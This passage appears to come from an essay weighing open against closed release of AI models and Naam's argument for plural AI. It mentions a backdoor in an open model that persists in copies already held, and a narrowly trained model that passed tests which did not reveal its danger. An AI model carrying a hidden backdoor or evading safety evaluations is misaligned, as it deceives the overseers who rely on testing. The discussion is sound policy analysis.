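These replies are a convincing argument against a monopoly but a less convincing one for publishing every model, because several closed companies could also check one another's models and give researchers supervised access to the weights. Checking also helps only if somebody can act on the results. A researcher who discovered a backdoor in an open model could warn its users, but the people who wanted the backdoor would keep their copies.

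Naam concedes that he would reconsider plural AI if he believed that a model could by itself pose a material risk of extinction. Most critics of open release think that such a model is possible and may come soon, so the disagreement is largely about when a model becomes that dangerous and whether anyone could tell in advance. A developer can release a closed model to a few people, watch what happens and change course, but it has to know whether an open model is that dangerous before publishing it. Its tests may be no better at revealing the danger than the ones that Anthropic's narrowly trained model passed.
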